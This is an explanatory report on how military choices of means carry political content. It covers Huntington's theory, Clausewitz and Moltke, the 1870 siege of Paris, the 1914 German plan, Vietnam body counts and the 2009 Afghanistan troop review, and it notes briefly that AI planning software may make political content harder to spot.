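# Political ends and military means: how operational choices carry political content, and what AI planners change

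## What is the division between political ends and military means?

A common rule in the study of civil-military relations, and in officer training, is that civilians decide what a war is for and soldiers decide how to fight it. In practice the two questions can be hard to separate, as a meeting in Washington on October 8, 2009 showed. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, wanted 40,000 more troops for a counterinsurgency campaign, which meant protecting the population and building up the Afghan state until it could hold off the Taliban without help. The figure looked like a specialist's estimate. His report on the war had used the word "defeat" fourteen times in reference to the Taliban, but when senior officials asked what he meant by it, he said he really meant "degrade". They asked whether the smaller aim needed fewer troops, and he said it did not.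 The political scientist Risa Brooks, who retells the episode in *Paradoxes of Professionalism* (2020), concludes that the general seems to have changed the campaign's goal on the spot.

President Barack Obama had announced that March that his own goal was to defeat al-Qaida in Afghanistan and Pakistan and prevent its return. How strong a Taliban the United States could tolerate was a political question, and a request for troops had implied an answer. This report uses "ends-means division of labor" for the rule that civilians set a war's political goals and soldiers choose the military methods.

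The division between political ends and military means is one way of exercising civilian control, the principle that the civilian government has the last word over the armed forces. In *The Civil-military Problematique*, Feaver (1996) described the difficulty of needing a military strong enough to do whatever civilians ask and subordinate enough to do only what they authorize. A government could meet the second requirement by approving every bombing target itself, or it could leave the conduct of the war to its generals and keep only the right to dismiss them. Both arrangements are compatible with civilian control, so a defender of the division has to show why it draws the line between the two jobs in the right place.

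### Levels of war and the planner's four terms

Officers usually sort war into three levels. At the strategic level, political leaders and the highest commanders decide what the war should achieve and what the country will commit to it. At the operational level, a commander arranges battles, movements and supply into a campaign. At the tactical level, units fight. In Afghanistan, keeping al-Qaida out was strategic, the counterinsurgency campaign was operational, and a patrol through one village was tactical. Samuel Huntington, the American political scientist who gave the ends-means rule its best-known defense, assigned policy and grand strategy to civilians and the two lower levels to soldiers, according to Classics of Strategy's review of *The Soldier and the State*.

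The two jobs meet at the middle level. The Strategy Bridge's *Blue Whales and Tiger Sharks*, an essay on politics and command, uses "operational artist" for the commander whose forces are to secure a policy objective. The commander has to turn that objective into places, dates and units. Here, an operational choice means any decision about how to use force, such as which targets to strike, when and where to act, which weapons to use and how much risk to accept. Such choices can also arise at the tactical level.

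Decisions by junior commanders can also carry political weight. Claremont Review of Books' *Eisenhower the Political General* starts from the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz's view that war continues policy by other means, and discusses where in the chain of command the political calculation should take place. Its examples are the captain of an American attack submarine during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and a lieutenant at Checkpoint Charlie, the crossing point between East and West Berlin. Both held tactical commands, but either might have had to reconcile his orders with his own sense of what the government wanted, and a mistake could have had consequences for the superpowers.

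Planners use a second scheme that divides a plan into four parts. Ends are the results sought, ways are the methods, means are the resources, and risk is the danger of failure or loss that remains once the planner has matched the other three as well as possible. In McChrystal's proposal, the end, as his report first put it, was the defeat of the Taliban; the way was counterinsurgency; the means were 40,000 additional troops; and the risk, if Washington sent too few, was what he called "mission failure". The scheme makes it look as if civilians set the ends and officers decide the rest. It also gives a quick check on a plan, because a change in the ends should normally change the other parts. When the goal went from "defeat" to "degrade" and the troop number stayed the same, officials had reason to wonder how closely that number had ever depended on the goal.

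### Huntington's bargain

Huntington's defense of the division in *The Soldier and the State* (1957) starts from two pressures on any army. The functional imperative comes from threats to the country's security, and the societal imperative comes from the country's dominant ideas and institutions. An army built only for the threat may become a danger at home, and one remade to suit its society may lose the qualities that let it fight.

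Americans had long managed this tension by keeping the army small between wars and dividing authority over it between the President and Congress. Atkinson (2023), in *Military Officers as Neo-Classical Professionals*, reconstructs why Huntington thought neither method would still work. The Soviet threat persisted in peacetime and missiles had made distance a poor defense, so the country could no longer rely on a small peacetime army. Huntington (1956), in *Civilian Control and the Constitution*, had already argued that the Constitution obstructs civilian control under twentieth-century conditions, because officers who answer to two civilian masters tend to get drawn into the quarrels between them.

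Huntington's solution depends on a skill particular to officers, the "management of violence", by which he meant planning, organizing and directing a body of people whose job is to use force. Firing the weapon is a different trade, and he counted only officers as members of the military profession. Officers' skill takes a career to learn, and outsiders cannot easily judge their work. He therefore proposed objective civilian control, under which soldiers stay out of politics and in return get autonomy in military matters.

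Huntington's best argument for why such officers should obey begins with the divisions among civilians. Parties, classes and branches of government would each like the army on their side. Under what he called subjective control, civilians secure the army by drawing it into their own politics and values, and he thought this always strengthens some civilians against others. A professional officer corps is of no use to a faction because it serves, in his words, "any civilian group which secures legitimate authority within the state". He described this method as "militarizing the military". Obedience is also part of the officer's working ethic. A commander depends on prompt and loyal obedience from every level below, and Huntington expected officers to show the same loyalty to the statesman.

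Huntington argued from the same premises that this arrangement makes a military more effective. He expected defeats if politicians made officers defer to them on matters officers understand better, and competence if politicians left officers alone to study war. In his theory, a government that accepts the bargain gives up nothing it needs, because the bargain minimizes the military's political power and maximizes the country's chance of being secure. The theory appeals to people mainly because it promises both.

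The claim also reflected its time. Andrew Milburn, in an essay on military dissent that appears as the U.S. Army's *Breaking Ranks*, points to the obvious need in the 1950s for central authority over nuclear weapons, and to General Douglas MacArthur's narrowly averted threat to carry the Korean War across the Yalu River. In that setting, a doctrine of strict obedience needed little defense. Milburn adds that Huntington gives officers some autonomy in their work but very little in matters of conscience. Atkinson goes further, arguing that an officer corps that will serve any legitimate government will also serve a criminal one, and that professionals have a second duty to keep those they serve from abusing their skill. The objection is serious, but it concerns wicked ends, and a government with decent ends could still lose control of the means.

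Huntington predicted that the United States could not sustain the forces it needed against the Soviet Union unless its liberal, anti-military outlook weakened. Classics of Strategy relays Feaver's reply, from his later book *Armed Servants*, that the country prevailed while growing more individualistic. Over the same decades, the officer corps became more political and civilians regularly intervened in military matters. A country can evidently get enough security without keeping the bargain, though nobody can say whether the United States would have been more secure if it had kept it.

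Huntington's history also has problems. He traced the professionalism of American officers to their isolation after the Civil War. In 1980 the historian John Gates went through the adjutant general's reports for 1867 to 1897 and found that between 17 and 44 percent of the officers present for duty in army commands were serving in the Department of the East or its equivalent, the most settled part of the country. Others had posts in Chicago, San Francisco and similar cities, so many officers had little of the isolation that Huntington thought made them professional. Both objections weaken his claim that separation makes soldiers expert and subordinate, but not the idea that soldiers should be both.

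### The hard case

Huntington knew that military and political decisions overlap. He granted that a commander may decide something on purely military grounds and only afterwards discover that it has political implications. Once "considerations of policy" appear, he held, the officer must stand aside and let the statesman decide. He recommended that officers whose posts require both kinds of judgment work out the military solution first, then make whatever changes their political advisers call for.

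Huntington also considered the opposite case, in which a statesman gives an order that is "militarily absurd". Here he thought that professional standards justify disobedience, provided that the matter is "completely removed from politics". Under the two passages, both of which Brooks quotes, the officer must yield if a decision has political implications and may refuse only if it has none. This division of authority therefore depends on somebody classifying the decision correctly before it is carried out.

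It is not obvious who would notice the political content of a military choice. The officer is nearest to the decision and understands it best, but Huntington also wanted officers to keep political considerations out of their professional analysis, so they have the least practice in seeing a plan's politics. The advisers become involved once a military solution exists. The statesman depends on what others bring him, and they have no reason to bring him a choice that looks purely technical.

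In McChrystal's case somebody did notice. His report had gone to the Pentagon on August 31, and the question about "defeat" came more than five weeks later, during a review that ran until late November. Huntington's procedure could work there because the decision was large, slow and already in front of the President's advisers. The procedure is much less reassuring when an officer several ranks down makes a choice in an afternoon about a bridge or a patrol route. Brooks and Eliot Cohen, whose *Supreme Command* is a study of civilian leaders in wartime, go further and doubt that the two spheres can be cleanly separated at all.

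### What officers learn

Officers are firmly taught this rule, above all in the United States. Brooks cites Major General William Rapp, a former commandant at both the Military Academy and the Army War College, who wrote that soldiers have grown up with Huntington's logic of separate spheres since they were junior lieutenants. According to Rapp, they learn that civilian leaders will state the ends clearly and that military advice should keep to "ways, means and risk". McChrystal had evidently learned the rule. In a 2019 interview, he recalled telling his staff in Afghanistan, "We are technicians", and that they would use the Sam Huntington model.

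General Martin Dempsey described the resulting habits in 2015, when he was chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior officer in the US military. He said officers spend decades learning to plan campaigns, and they start with a clear objective. They then develop three courses of action, or complete candidate plans, at high, medium and low risk, and pick the middle one. Elected officials, he said, do the reverse. They ask what options they have and work back to an objective, and Dempsey put the likelihood of their starting with a well-defined one at "almost zero". If he is right, the staff must often start planning before civilians have set an objective, and will have to assume one.

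More recent accounts agree that the teaching remains strong. *Improving Advice and Earning Autonomy* (The Strategy Bridge, 2017) says that virtually every American discussion of civil-military relations begins with Huntington, and it deplores this influence. A 2025 review from NDU Press, the publisher of the US National Defense University, notes that military education "still relies heavily" on objective control, although any officer who has served in Washington knows that senior commanders are frequently asked to take part in political decisions. Huntington's book is also read abroad. *Soldier and State*, an entry on the Australian Army's professional education site, The Cove, introduces it as a classic text.

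Officers may retain only part of this bargain. Small Wars Journal (2025) bluntly describes the usual understanding as one in which politicians grant the military autonomy and the military leaves politicians alone, and quotes the historian Samuel Watson's summary, "No coup, no problem." The surveys that Brooks collects also suggest this. Majorities in a late-1990s study and in Heidi Urben's 2009 survey of more than 4,000 active-duty Army officers said military leaders should insist on their judgment about which units to send abroad, whereas Huntington would have had them advise. Support for political neutrality was weaker. A quarter of Urben's respondents thought it proper for serving soldiers to criticize elected officials in public, and a third wanted no limits on soldiers' public political expression.

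These figures show how common the attitudes are, but not whether Huntington's book produced them. The surveys, as Brooks reports them, do not compare officers who absorbed his theory with officers who never encountered it, and she grants that organizations of every kind resent interference. She claims only that the theory turns an ordinary irritation into a matter of principle. Many civilians share the principle. In a 2013 survey, 83 percent of civilians agreed that a wartime president should basically follow the advice of the generals.

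AI planners are software that generates, ranks or recommends courses of action or targets, whether or not a human makes the final decision. They would take over part of the work that Huntington reserved for the officer's expertise. When a technical choice has political content, his answer depends on a person recognizing that content before the choice takes effect. That may be less likely when software has drawn up the options and staff have only minutes to choose among them.

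## Did Clausewitz and Moltke agree on where policy stops?

The Prussian military thinkers Carl von Clausewitz and Helmuth von Moltke agreed that governments fight for political purposes, but disagreed about whether policy should shape a war once the fighting starts. Clausewitz thought it should continue to do so until the peace. Moltke, chief of the Prussian and later the German General Staff from 1857 to 1888, thought policy should govern the beginning and end of a war, and that the army's leaders should act independently in between.

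### Policy throughout the war

Clausewitz's *On War* defines war as a duel on a large scale. In the abstract, neither fighter can safely hold back, because the other might not, so both go to the limit of their strength. Real wars rarely go that far, because the opponents already know something about each other, neither can use all its resources in one blow, and the loser may recover later. *Political Control Over the Use of Force* (Nielsen, 2001) traces how this reasoning leads to Clausewitz's line that war continues policy by other means. Once the pressure toward extremes weakens, the war's original purpose can again determine how much effort to make. When the effort exceeds what the purpose is worth, Clausewitz wanted the government to give up the purpose and make peace.

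That argument leaves open who should plan the campaigns. In *On War, vol. 3*, Clausewitz wrote that war has "a grammar of its own, but its logic is not peculiar to itself". The grammar covers what officers learn about movement, supply and surprise. The logic is the reason for doing one thing rather than another, and it comes from the political situation. Clausewitz therefore rejected purely military judgment on a major plan, and thought it absurd to show a general the available forces and ask him for a purely military plan. Huntington, who drew on Clausewitz, later recommended a procedure close to this.

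Clausewitz also thought that people who complained of political interference in war were usually complaining about a bad policy. He made an exception for a statesman who expects a military measure to do something it cannot do, like a person who speaks a foreign language badly and says what he does not mean. Clausewitz's remedy was to bring the commander-in-chief into the cabinet. In the first German edition, of 1832, the purpose was for the cabinet to share in the commander's decisions, but in the second, of 1853, it was for the commander to share in the cabinet's. The older English translation follows the later wording, while the modern one by Michael Howard and Peter Paret, quoted in Pfitzner's *War Without Policy* (2022), follows the original. Officers who read the later German text read that the general should have a voice in policy, which is nearly the opposite of what Clausewitz had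 written.

Clausewitz's word *Politik* is also ambiguous. According to The American Interest's *A Clausewitz for Every Season* (2007), Howard and Paret tend to translate it as "policy", although "politics" would be equally acceptable. A general can receive a policy in a written directive before the campaign, but politics also includes quarrels among ministers, the doubts of allies and the enemy's calculations, all of which keep changing during the campaign.

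### Telling a patrol from a plan

Clausewitz did set one limit on policy. "Vedettes are not planted, patrols do not make their rounds from political considerations," he wrote. (A vedette is a mounted sentry.) But he added that such considerations matter greatly in planning a war or a campaign, "and often even for a battle". Planning a battle is normally a tactical job, so his limit does not separate strategy from tactics. Nielsen searched *On War* for a clear boundary between the commander's business and the statesman's and concluded that Clausewitz does not draw one.

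Clausewitz comes closest to offering a test when he argues for involving the cabinet because nobody can make the principal plans of a war without insight into political relations. His reason suggests asking whether an officer could make a given decision well while knowing nothing of what the government wants, what its allies will tolerate or how the enemy will interpret it. The answer is usually yes for a sentry roster and no for an invasion route through a neutral country. Because the question concerns what a decision depends on, and not its size or the rank of the person making it, it can identify a small decision with large consequences.

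Like Huntington's rule, the test relies on somebody noticing a decision's political content in time. Its result also depends on the kind of war. Clausewitz described wars of weak motive that shrink to threats and negotiation, in which the main task is to prevent "the half War from changing into a complete one". A patrol that blunders into an enemy post could cause that change. Nielsen likewise thinks it consistent with Clausewitz's analysis that tactical operations may be political when a war's purposes are limited. Clausewitz's remark about patrols makes more sense as a description of what usually happens than as a rule about who may decide.

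Clausewitz said little about what a commander should do when the government misunderstands war. He assumed that policy represents the interests of the whole community and that the government understands war. Nielsen notes that Clausewitz, despite his many historical examples, never describes a general and a political leader confronting each other over strategy.

### Moltke's case for independence

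In a short essay on strategy in 1871, Moltke wrote that policy uses war for its own purposes and acts decisively on the war's beginning and end. During the war, the government may raise its demands or settle for less. Since the army's leaders cannot know which it will do, he argued, they should aim at the highest goal their means allow. They serve policy best this way, working for its purposes but acting independently of it. *The Science of War*, an American newspaper article from Moltke's lifetime, translates the passage as saying that politics influences war from first to last. Moltke's German mentions only the beginning and the end, and that difference accounts for most of his disagreement with Clausewitz.

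Moltke had good reasons for his position. Each victory gives more bargaining power to a government that has not decided what peace to ask for, and a general who holds back to suit its current demands may leave it too weak to press later ones. Moltke also held that no commander can follow a campaign plan point by point, because the first major encounter with the enemy changes the situation. Someone near the front then has to decide quickly. Clausewitz had recognized this difficulty too. Nielsen quotes his remark that an advancing army suffers when the monarch is elsewhere, because messages take time and even the widest powers delegated to a commander will not cover every contingency.

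Expertise and secrecy were also reasons to leave operations to the soldiers. By 1870 the General Staff was moving hundreds of thousands of men by rail, on timetables that few outsiders could check, and a minister who asked to send one corps elsewhere could disrupt the trains of several others without knowing it. A surprise opening attack also depends on few people knowing the plan. Lawrence Freedman, the historian who wrote *Command*, gives similar reasons for delegating today, as Raphael Cohen explains in *Book Review Roundtable* (Dempsey, Cohen and colleagues). Subordinates are often closer to events and understand them better, and delegation saves the senior commander's time. But Freedman also writes of "the unavoidable political nature of operational decisions", so a leader who delegates them also delegates some political choices.

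Moltke's argument is weak because it assumes that the highest military goal always helps the government. Pfitzner's counterexample is Prussia's war against Austria in 1866, in which totally defeating Austria would have had unwelcome political consequences. Otto von Bismarck, Prussia's minister-president, wanted a quick and lenient peace before France could intervene. An army that kept pursuing the highest military goal would have been working against its own government, however loyal its officers were.

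### Paris, 1870–71

The two views clashed during the Franco-Prussian War. German armies captured Emperor Napoleon III at Sedan in early September 1870 and surrounded Paris on September 19, but a new republican government refused to give up territory and raised fresh armies in the provinces. King William, Moltke and Bismarck, by then also chancellor of the North German Confederation, set up quarters at Versailles. Moltke expected hunger to make the city surrender. He did not want to start a bombardment he could not keep up, because the heavy guns and large stocks of shells had to come over damaged railways and then by wagon.

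Bismarck wanted the bombardment to begin as soon as possible, because a long siege gave the neutral powers time to mediate or to call a congress that might deny Prussia the French territory it wanted. The danger grew at the end of October, when Russia renounced the limits on its Black Sea fleet that it had accepted after the Crimean War. The powers agreed to discuss this at a conference in London, where somebody could easily have raised the war in France as well. Bismarck considered the timing of the bombardment a diplomatic matter, but he could not judge it properly because the staff, which treated it as a matter of guns and ammunition, kept him out of its briefings.

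Only the king could decide between them. In December he chose to bombard Paris as soon as supplies allowed, and the guns opened fire on an outlying French position on December 27 and on the city in early January. The shelling killed about a hundred civilians but did not make Paris surrender. When the French asked for terms later that month, the city was almost out of food. Moltke had been right that hunger would force a surrender. The bombardment Bismarck wanted achieved little, but he was right that the date mattered for reasons no artillery officer could assess.

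Meanwhile, Moltke and Bismarck had also begun to quarrel over how the war should end. On December 5 Moltke wrote to General Trochu, the governor of Paris, that the Germans had beaten a French army on the Loire, and offered to let a French officer come and check. Moltke regarded this as ordinary correspondence between soldiers, but Bismarck saw it as an attempt to open negotiations behind his back. In January Moltke wanted to take the garrison to Germany as prisoners and carry the war into southern France until the country could no longer resist. Bismarck wanted an armistice that would leave a French government able to hold elections and sign a peace. Moltke's own rule left the end of a war to policy, but it did not specify when that end began.

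On January 25, 1871, Emperor William sided with Bismarck, his chancellor. He told Moltke to keep Bismarck informed of operations and not to correspond with the French on political matters without consulting him. Moltke protested that the chancellor and the chief of staff were equals, each answerable only to the monarch. On January 28, Bismarck concluded the armistice largely on his own terms.

### The German plan of 1914

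William had settled the dispute without changing the institutions that produced it. In Pfitzner's account, the new empire's army and civilian government each answered to the emperor, and no one below him coordinated the two. Chiefs of the General Staff could keep their plans largely to themselves. Pfitzner, citing the historian Gerhard Gross, writes that no chief shared his war plans with the minister of war until 1912.

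Germany expected to fight France and Russia at once, and Count Alfred von Schlieffen, chief of the General Staff from 1891 to 1906, looked for a way to beat France before Russia was ready. His 1905 memorandum proposed sending most of the army around the French border fortresses, through Belgium and the Netherlands. His successor, Moltke's nephew, the younger Moltke, decided to leave the Netherlands neutral so that Germany could keep trading through Dutch ports. As a result, the northern armies had to pass through a narrow gap at Liège and seize the Belgian forts there within days of mobilization.

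Each step saved time or solved a supply problem, but together the steps decided much of Germany's foreign policy. A crisis with Russia over the Balkans would begin with an attack on France. Germany would violate the neutrality of Belgium, which Britain and Prussia had guaranteed by treaty, and so probably bring Britain into the war. Diplomats would have almost no time to negotiate between mobilization and the first battle. In 1913 the younger Moltke also stopped work on the alternative plan, which would have sent most of the army against Russia.

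On August 1, 1914, Emperor William II received a report from his ambassador in London that seemed to promise British and French neutrality if Germany left France alone. He proposed sending the whole army east. Moltke, by his own account, replied that this was impossible because nobody could improvise the deployment of an army of millions. The offer turned out to rest on a misunderstanding, so Germany never had to redirect the army. Clausewitz had compared a war that pushes policy aside to a mine that can explode only in the way it was set. He called this a mistaken picture of real war, but it fits the emperor's position that evening fairly well.

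Historians disagree about how rigid the Schlieffen plan was. Gerhard Ritter, who published Schlieffen's memorandum in the 1950s, treated it as a military gamble that restricted statesmen's choices, and A. J. P. Taylor blamed railway timetables for the war. Terence Zuber argued from 1999 that the memorandum was mainly a plea for a larger army, since it used divisions that Germany did not have, and that no Schlieffen plan in the usual sense existed. Gross replied with surviving staff documents in a chapter called "There Was a Schlieffen Plan". Hermann von Staabs, a former head of the General Staff's railway section, knew the railways but also had his old section's reputation to defend. He claimed in 1925 that they could have sent several armies east within about two weeks.

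Marc Trachtenberg shifts more of the responsibility to the civilians, arguing that German leaders understood what mobilization meant and that the generals did not take the decision away from them. Chancellors had known for years that the army intended to cross Belgium. Friedrich von Holstein, a senior official at the Foreign Office, had said around 1900 that diplomacy must adapt if the chief of staff thought the move necessary. This undermines the idea that a timetable trapped unsuspecting politicians, but the plan still confined them. Even if Staabs was right about the railways, the government had only one worked-out course of action on August 1, because the General Staff had dropped the other in peacetime and the civilian leaders had not insisted on keeping it.

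### What each side can claim

Moltke's supporters can point out that campaigns require quick decisions from trained people, and that he judged better than Bismarck what would make Paris surrender. His rule also does little harm in a war for national survival. According to Nielsen, Clausewitz thought that political and military perspectives tend to converge in the most intense wars, when the government also wants the enemy's complete defeat. The rule does more harm as the government's aims become more limited.

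Clausewitz's supporters have the better account of 1914, when a staff that considered itself apolitical had effectively chosen Germany's enemies in advance. But political control does not guarantee good policy, and Clausewitz never claimed it did. He attributed twenty years of French victories after the Revolution mainly to the mistaken policies of the governments that opposed France. Those governments' military advisers could not have corrected the mistakes, he added, because they shared the same outdated idea of war. A cabinet that examines its army's plans may still choose badly, but it can ask for a second plan while there is time to prepare one.

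## How can a choice of means decide a question of ends?

The officers who planned Germany's war of 1914 settled much of its foreign policy without having to want political power. A decision about how to fight can settle what a war is for in at least five ways, which often overlap:

- Enemies and allies draw conclusions from it. A government that sends troops whenever an ally gets into trouble teaches the ally to wait for them.
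- It can remove options that the government would later have liked to have. An army that gives its partner aircraft only foreign contractors can repair will find it hard to go home.
- It divides danger among people. An officer who shells a village before his infantry enters it makes his soldiers safer and the villagers less safe.
- It can put a proxy measure, meaning a countable quantity, in place of a goal that is hard to measure, as American commanders did in Vietnam when they judged progress by enemy dead.
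- It can limit what leaders get to choose from. An admiral who keeps one course of action inside the Pentagon has made part of the President's decision.

### Messages, commitments and risk

In 2007 President George W. Bush sent five more brigades to Iraq in what became known as the surge. General Dempsey was then in charge of building up the Iraqi army and police. He told Hooker and Collins (2015), in *From the Chairman*, that he had advised letting the Iraqis lead the effort with more American help, because their government might otherwise conclude that American troops would rush in every time violence rose. Violence did fall after the surge, but in his view the government wasted the time this gave it, perhaps because it now expected a rescue. Dempsey calls this debatable, and he had argued for the rejected plan. Still, his concern was what an ally would learn from the surge, which planners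 could not determine from the number of brigades or their skill.

Dempsey also recalled thinking that the Americans would never get out of Baghdad because of all the headquarters, intelligence and supply systems they had built there. In Afghanistan, the design of the local army committed them to staying. In *Why a Political Sensibility Is Important to Successful Military Command*, Jason Dempsey (a different Dempsey, and a former infantry officer), Cohen and colleagues attribute that army's collapse in 2021 partly to its dependence on advanced weapons that the United States supplied and maintained. Four successive presidents had been uneasy about a long stay, while the military pursued a plan that by its own account needed at least a generation.

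A choice of means can also keep options open. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld pressed for a ground force about two-fifths the size of the one that had fought Iraq in 1991. According to the Claremont Review of Books' review of Eliot Cohen's *Supreme Command*, he wanted a force that the United States could easily withdraw if an attack came to seem unwise, and that would let other governments keep believing a peaceful settlement was possible. The small size that made the war easier to call off also drew objections from critics, who said the force could not run Iraq afterwards.

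Cohen's best example of divided danger comes from the Second World War, when Winston Churchill presided over a decision about whether to raise the speed of Atlantic convoys by two knots. Britain's survival depended on the cargoes. Ships in the faster convoys would be safer, but those too slow to join would face greater danger. The Royal Navy could estimate the losses either way, but those estimates could not determine how much danger the crews of slow ships should accept for everyone else's benefit.

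### The body count in Vietnam

American forces in South Vietnam had no front line whose movement could show who was winning. General William Westmoreland, who commanded them from 1964 to 1968, pursued a strategy of attrition, in which his troops were to kill enemy soldiers faster than North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, the communist-led insurgents in the South, could replace them. The moment when losses overtook replacements was called the "crossover point". The political goal was a South Vietnamese government that could survive on its own, but nobody had a daily figure for progress toward it.

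After a fight, a unit reported the enemy dead it had found, and often those it thought it had killed. Headquarters totaled the reports and compared them with estimates of enemy recruitment and infiltration from the North. Superiors also compared units by their counts and by the number of enemy dead for each American death, so an officer's career could depend on these figures. Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, later surveyed Army generals who had served in Vietnam, and more than half of those who replied said the counts were often too high.

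The body count also affected how units fought. During Operation Speedy Express in the Mekong Delta, from December 1968 to May 1969, the 9th Infantry Division claimed 10,899 enemy dead but captured only 748 weapons. The Army's inspector general later estimated 5,000 to 7,000 civilian casualties. Each dead villager reported as an insurgent raised the count and probably made the survivors less likely to support the government in Saigon.

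Even honest body counts would have been misleading. In April 1967 Westmoreland told President Lyndon Johnson that his forces had apparently reached the crossover point, where enemy losses exceed replacements, in most of the country. Johnson asked whether the enemy could add divisions too. About 200,000 North Vietnamese men reached military age each year. Pentagon analysts also found that the communist side started most of the fights, so it could limit its losses by fighting less. The strategy assumed that Hanoi's leaders would give up at some number of dead. That was a judgment about how much they cared about unifying Vietnam, and counting bodies could not test it.

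Civilian leaders had accepted the measure themselves. At a conference in Honolulu in February 1966, senior American officials set a goal for the year of destroying enemy forces as fast as the enemy could field them. Cohen therefore rejects the common complaint that Johnson and his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, lost the war by interfering. According to the Claremont Review of Books summary of his argument, they immersed themselves in the wrong details and never checked attrition against events in the field.

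A proxy measure can affect policy even when everybody reports honestly. In Iraq in 2006, the general commanding the combat troops judged his success by the level of violence, while Dempsey judged his by the growth of the Iraqi forces. The combat commander asked for more American brigades, and each man's advice on the surge was sound by his own measure. Choosing between their advice meant deciding whether the United States cared more about a quick calm or about an Iraqi state that could keep order itself.

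### The options for Afghanistan in 2009

If Dempsey is right that politicians work back from options to an objective, whoever compiles the list of options helps set the goal. He thought officers should accept this habit and work with it. He also said he would never support an option that was not feasible, suitable and acceptable. Feasibility is mostly for officers to judge, but acceptability depends on what the country is willing to bear. Cohen warns that when planners decide what losses the public will tolerate, they make a choice for which they are neither especially qualified nor finally responsible.

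President Obama's 2009 review is the best-documented case of a disputed list of options. American intelligence agencies estimated that al-Qaida, the group he wanted to defeat, had around a hundred members in Afghanistan. Vice President Joe Biden favored using special forces and drones against al-Qaida and sending a limited number of extra troops to train Afghans. When the White House asked General McChrystal to assess this approach, he dismissed it in two pages. General James Cartwright, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, then developed a hybrid that needed 10,000 to 20,000 more troops, at most half of McChrystal's request. According to accounts that Brooks cites, Admiral Michael Mullen, the chairman, disliked the hybrid so much that he barred it from leaving the Pentagon.

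Meanwhile, the preferred option was gaining support in public. General David Petraeus, McChrystal's superior, called for a "fully resourced" counterinsurgency in a newspaper interview, and Mullen told senators that he supported one. Someone leaked McChrystal's assessment to the *Washington Post*. Asked in London whether he would back a plan focused on al-Qaida, McChrystal flatly said no. Obama remarked that the military had pressured him, and Mullen reportedly replied, "We would never do that."

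Mullen may have meant it. Brooks argues that officers who think of themselves as apolitical by profession tend to judge their conduct by its motives and overlook its effects, but civilians noticed the effects. Payne (2023), a study of the Iraq War, describes the strategies that civilian leaders use to avoid the domestic penalty for seeming to go against the military's preferences. That penalty can make an option hard to refuse even when the President knows about the alternatives.

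In late November Obama approved 30,000 more troops, who were to begin leaving in July 2011. The troops weakened the Taliban in the south but did little to stabilize the Afghan state. During the review, civilians had repeatedly asked about corruption in the Afghan government and the refuge Pakistan gave the Taliban. Brooks finds that the generals tended to pass over both subjects. Years later, General John Nicholson, then the American commander, said that earlier commanders had failed to understand these two problems.

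This does not prove that Cartwright's hybrid would have done better, since nobody tried it. The accounts rely heavily on what participants told journalists afterwards, but they suggest that Obama had less choice than the constitutional position implied. McChrystal's comment that he and his staff were "technicians" on this war is consistent with that, because a technician is responsible for the method, and the method he had chosen required rebuilding a state.

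### Obedience without control

Brooks finds three paradoxes in Huntington's model. One is that officers fail to recognize their own political acts. Another is that a government can have authority over its forces without controlling them. Even if officers carry out every order, the government lacks control if it cannot find out whether its forces are serving its aims. Civilians also cannot easily choose a sensible goal without knowing its likely cost, duration and chance of success, which they can learn only by talking with officers before the goal is fixed.

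The model also affects civilians. President Donald Trump said in 2017 that he let the majors and captains do their job without calling him for approval. That October, the American command in Afghanistan began withholding figures on the performance and casualties of Afghan forces, although training those forces was central to any plan for leaving. In 2019 it stopped assessing which districts the Taliban controlled. John Sopko, the inspector general for Afghan reconstruction, complained that almost every measure of success or failure was now secret or no longer existed. The old figures were imperfect, but without them outsiders had a hard time seeing whether the campaign was helping the United States to leave.

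Brooks's paradox about effectiveness is that the model improves fighting but weakens strategy. If civilians refuse the resources officers request, officers may proceed with fewer resources and a doubtful aim, or publicly press for more. Either way, they can later blame the civilians for failure. Commanders who win their battles may count that as success even if the political goal becomes harder to reach. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Civil-Military Relations and the U.S. Strategy Deficit* gives an example from 2003. General Tommy Franks, who led the invasion of Iraq, wanted Washington to stick to policy and strategy and "leave me the hell alone to run the war". Planning for the invasion took eighteen months, while planning for the occupation began only a couple of months beforehand.

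Cohen calls his alternative the unequal dialogue. Civilian leaders question their commanders throughout a war and expect blunt disagreement in private, but they have the final word. No subject is closed to them in principle, though how far they probe depends on the circumstances. Cohen gives two reasons for this arrangement besides the political content of operations. First, professionals often disagree. In the First World War, the French premier Georges Clemenceau had to arbitrate between Ferdinand Foch, who favored the offensive, and Philippe Pétain, who favored the defensive. Second, officers who rise in peacetime may prove unfit for war, and a leader can learn this only by dealing with them closely.

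The evidence for the unequal dialogue comes mostly from Lincoln, Clemenceau, Churchill and David Ben-Gurion, Israel's founding leader. Cohen picked them because they were great war leaders, so we can learn little from them about what an average politician would do with the same license. Iraq was a more ordinary test. In 2003 Cohen judged that Rumsfeld's constant questioning of his generals had followed the model and produced a swift victory. By 2005 he wrote that he had not known how incompetent the occupation would be. A defense secretary can question his generals relentlessly about the size of the invasion and still neglect what comes after it.

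### The case for leaving it to the officers

Cohen himself thinks that a politician who tries to dictate military action is almost always being foolish. Civilian ignorance can kill people. In 2003 Bernard Kerik, the senior police trainer for the American-led occupation authority, wanted to keep the military out of training the Iraqi police. He taught recruits to walk a beat and direct traffic, as if for a city at peace. Dempsey, who then commanded a division in Baghdad and had seen the insurgency at close range, told Hooker and Collins that the graduates went into the streets without enough weapons or protected stations and "were slaughtered".

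Meddling also damages coherence, because a leader who changes one part of a plan may not know which other units were relying on it. If he does it often, commanders will start to wait for instructions. But officers have blind spots too. The Foreign Policy Research Institute points out that the generals who criticized Rumsfeld had not foreseen the Iraqi insurgency either. The Army did not initially ask for armored Humvees and put its money into larger equipment. Officers' expertise is a strong reason to listen to them about methods, but a weaker reason to let them decide which problem they are solving.

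A defender of the division of labor between ends and means can also concede that the border between them is blurred. Speed limits do not mark the exact point at which driving becomes dangerous, but they save people from arguing over each case. The division can likewise work as a presumption that officers decide how to fight unless a civilian gives a reason to step in, and that civilians decide the aims unless they ask for help. Without it, politicians might interfere in trivial matters or reward loyal generals, and officers might feel free to campaign for their policies. Brooks accepts that the existing norms support nonpartisanship, deference to civilians and skill in battle, and she wants a better account of professionalism to build on them.

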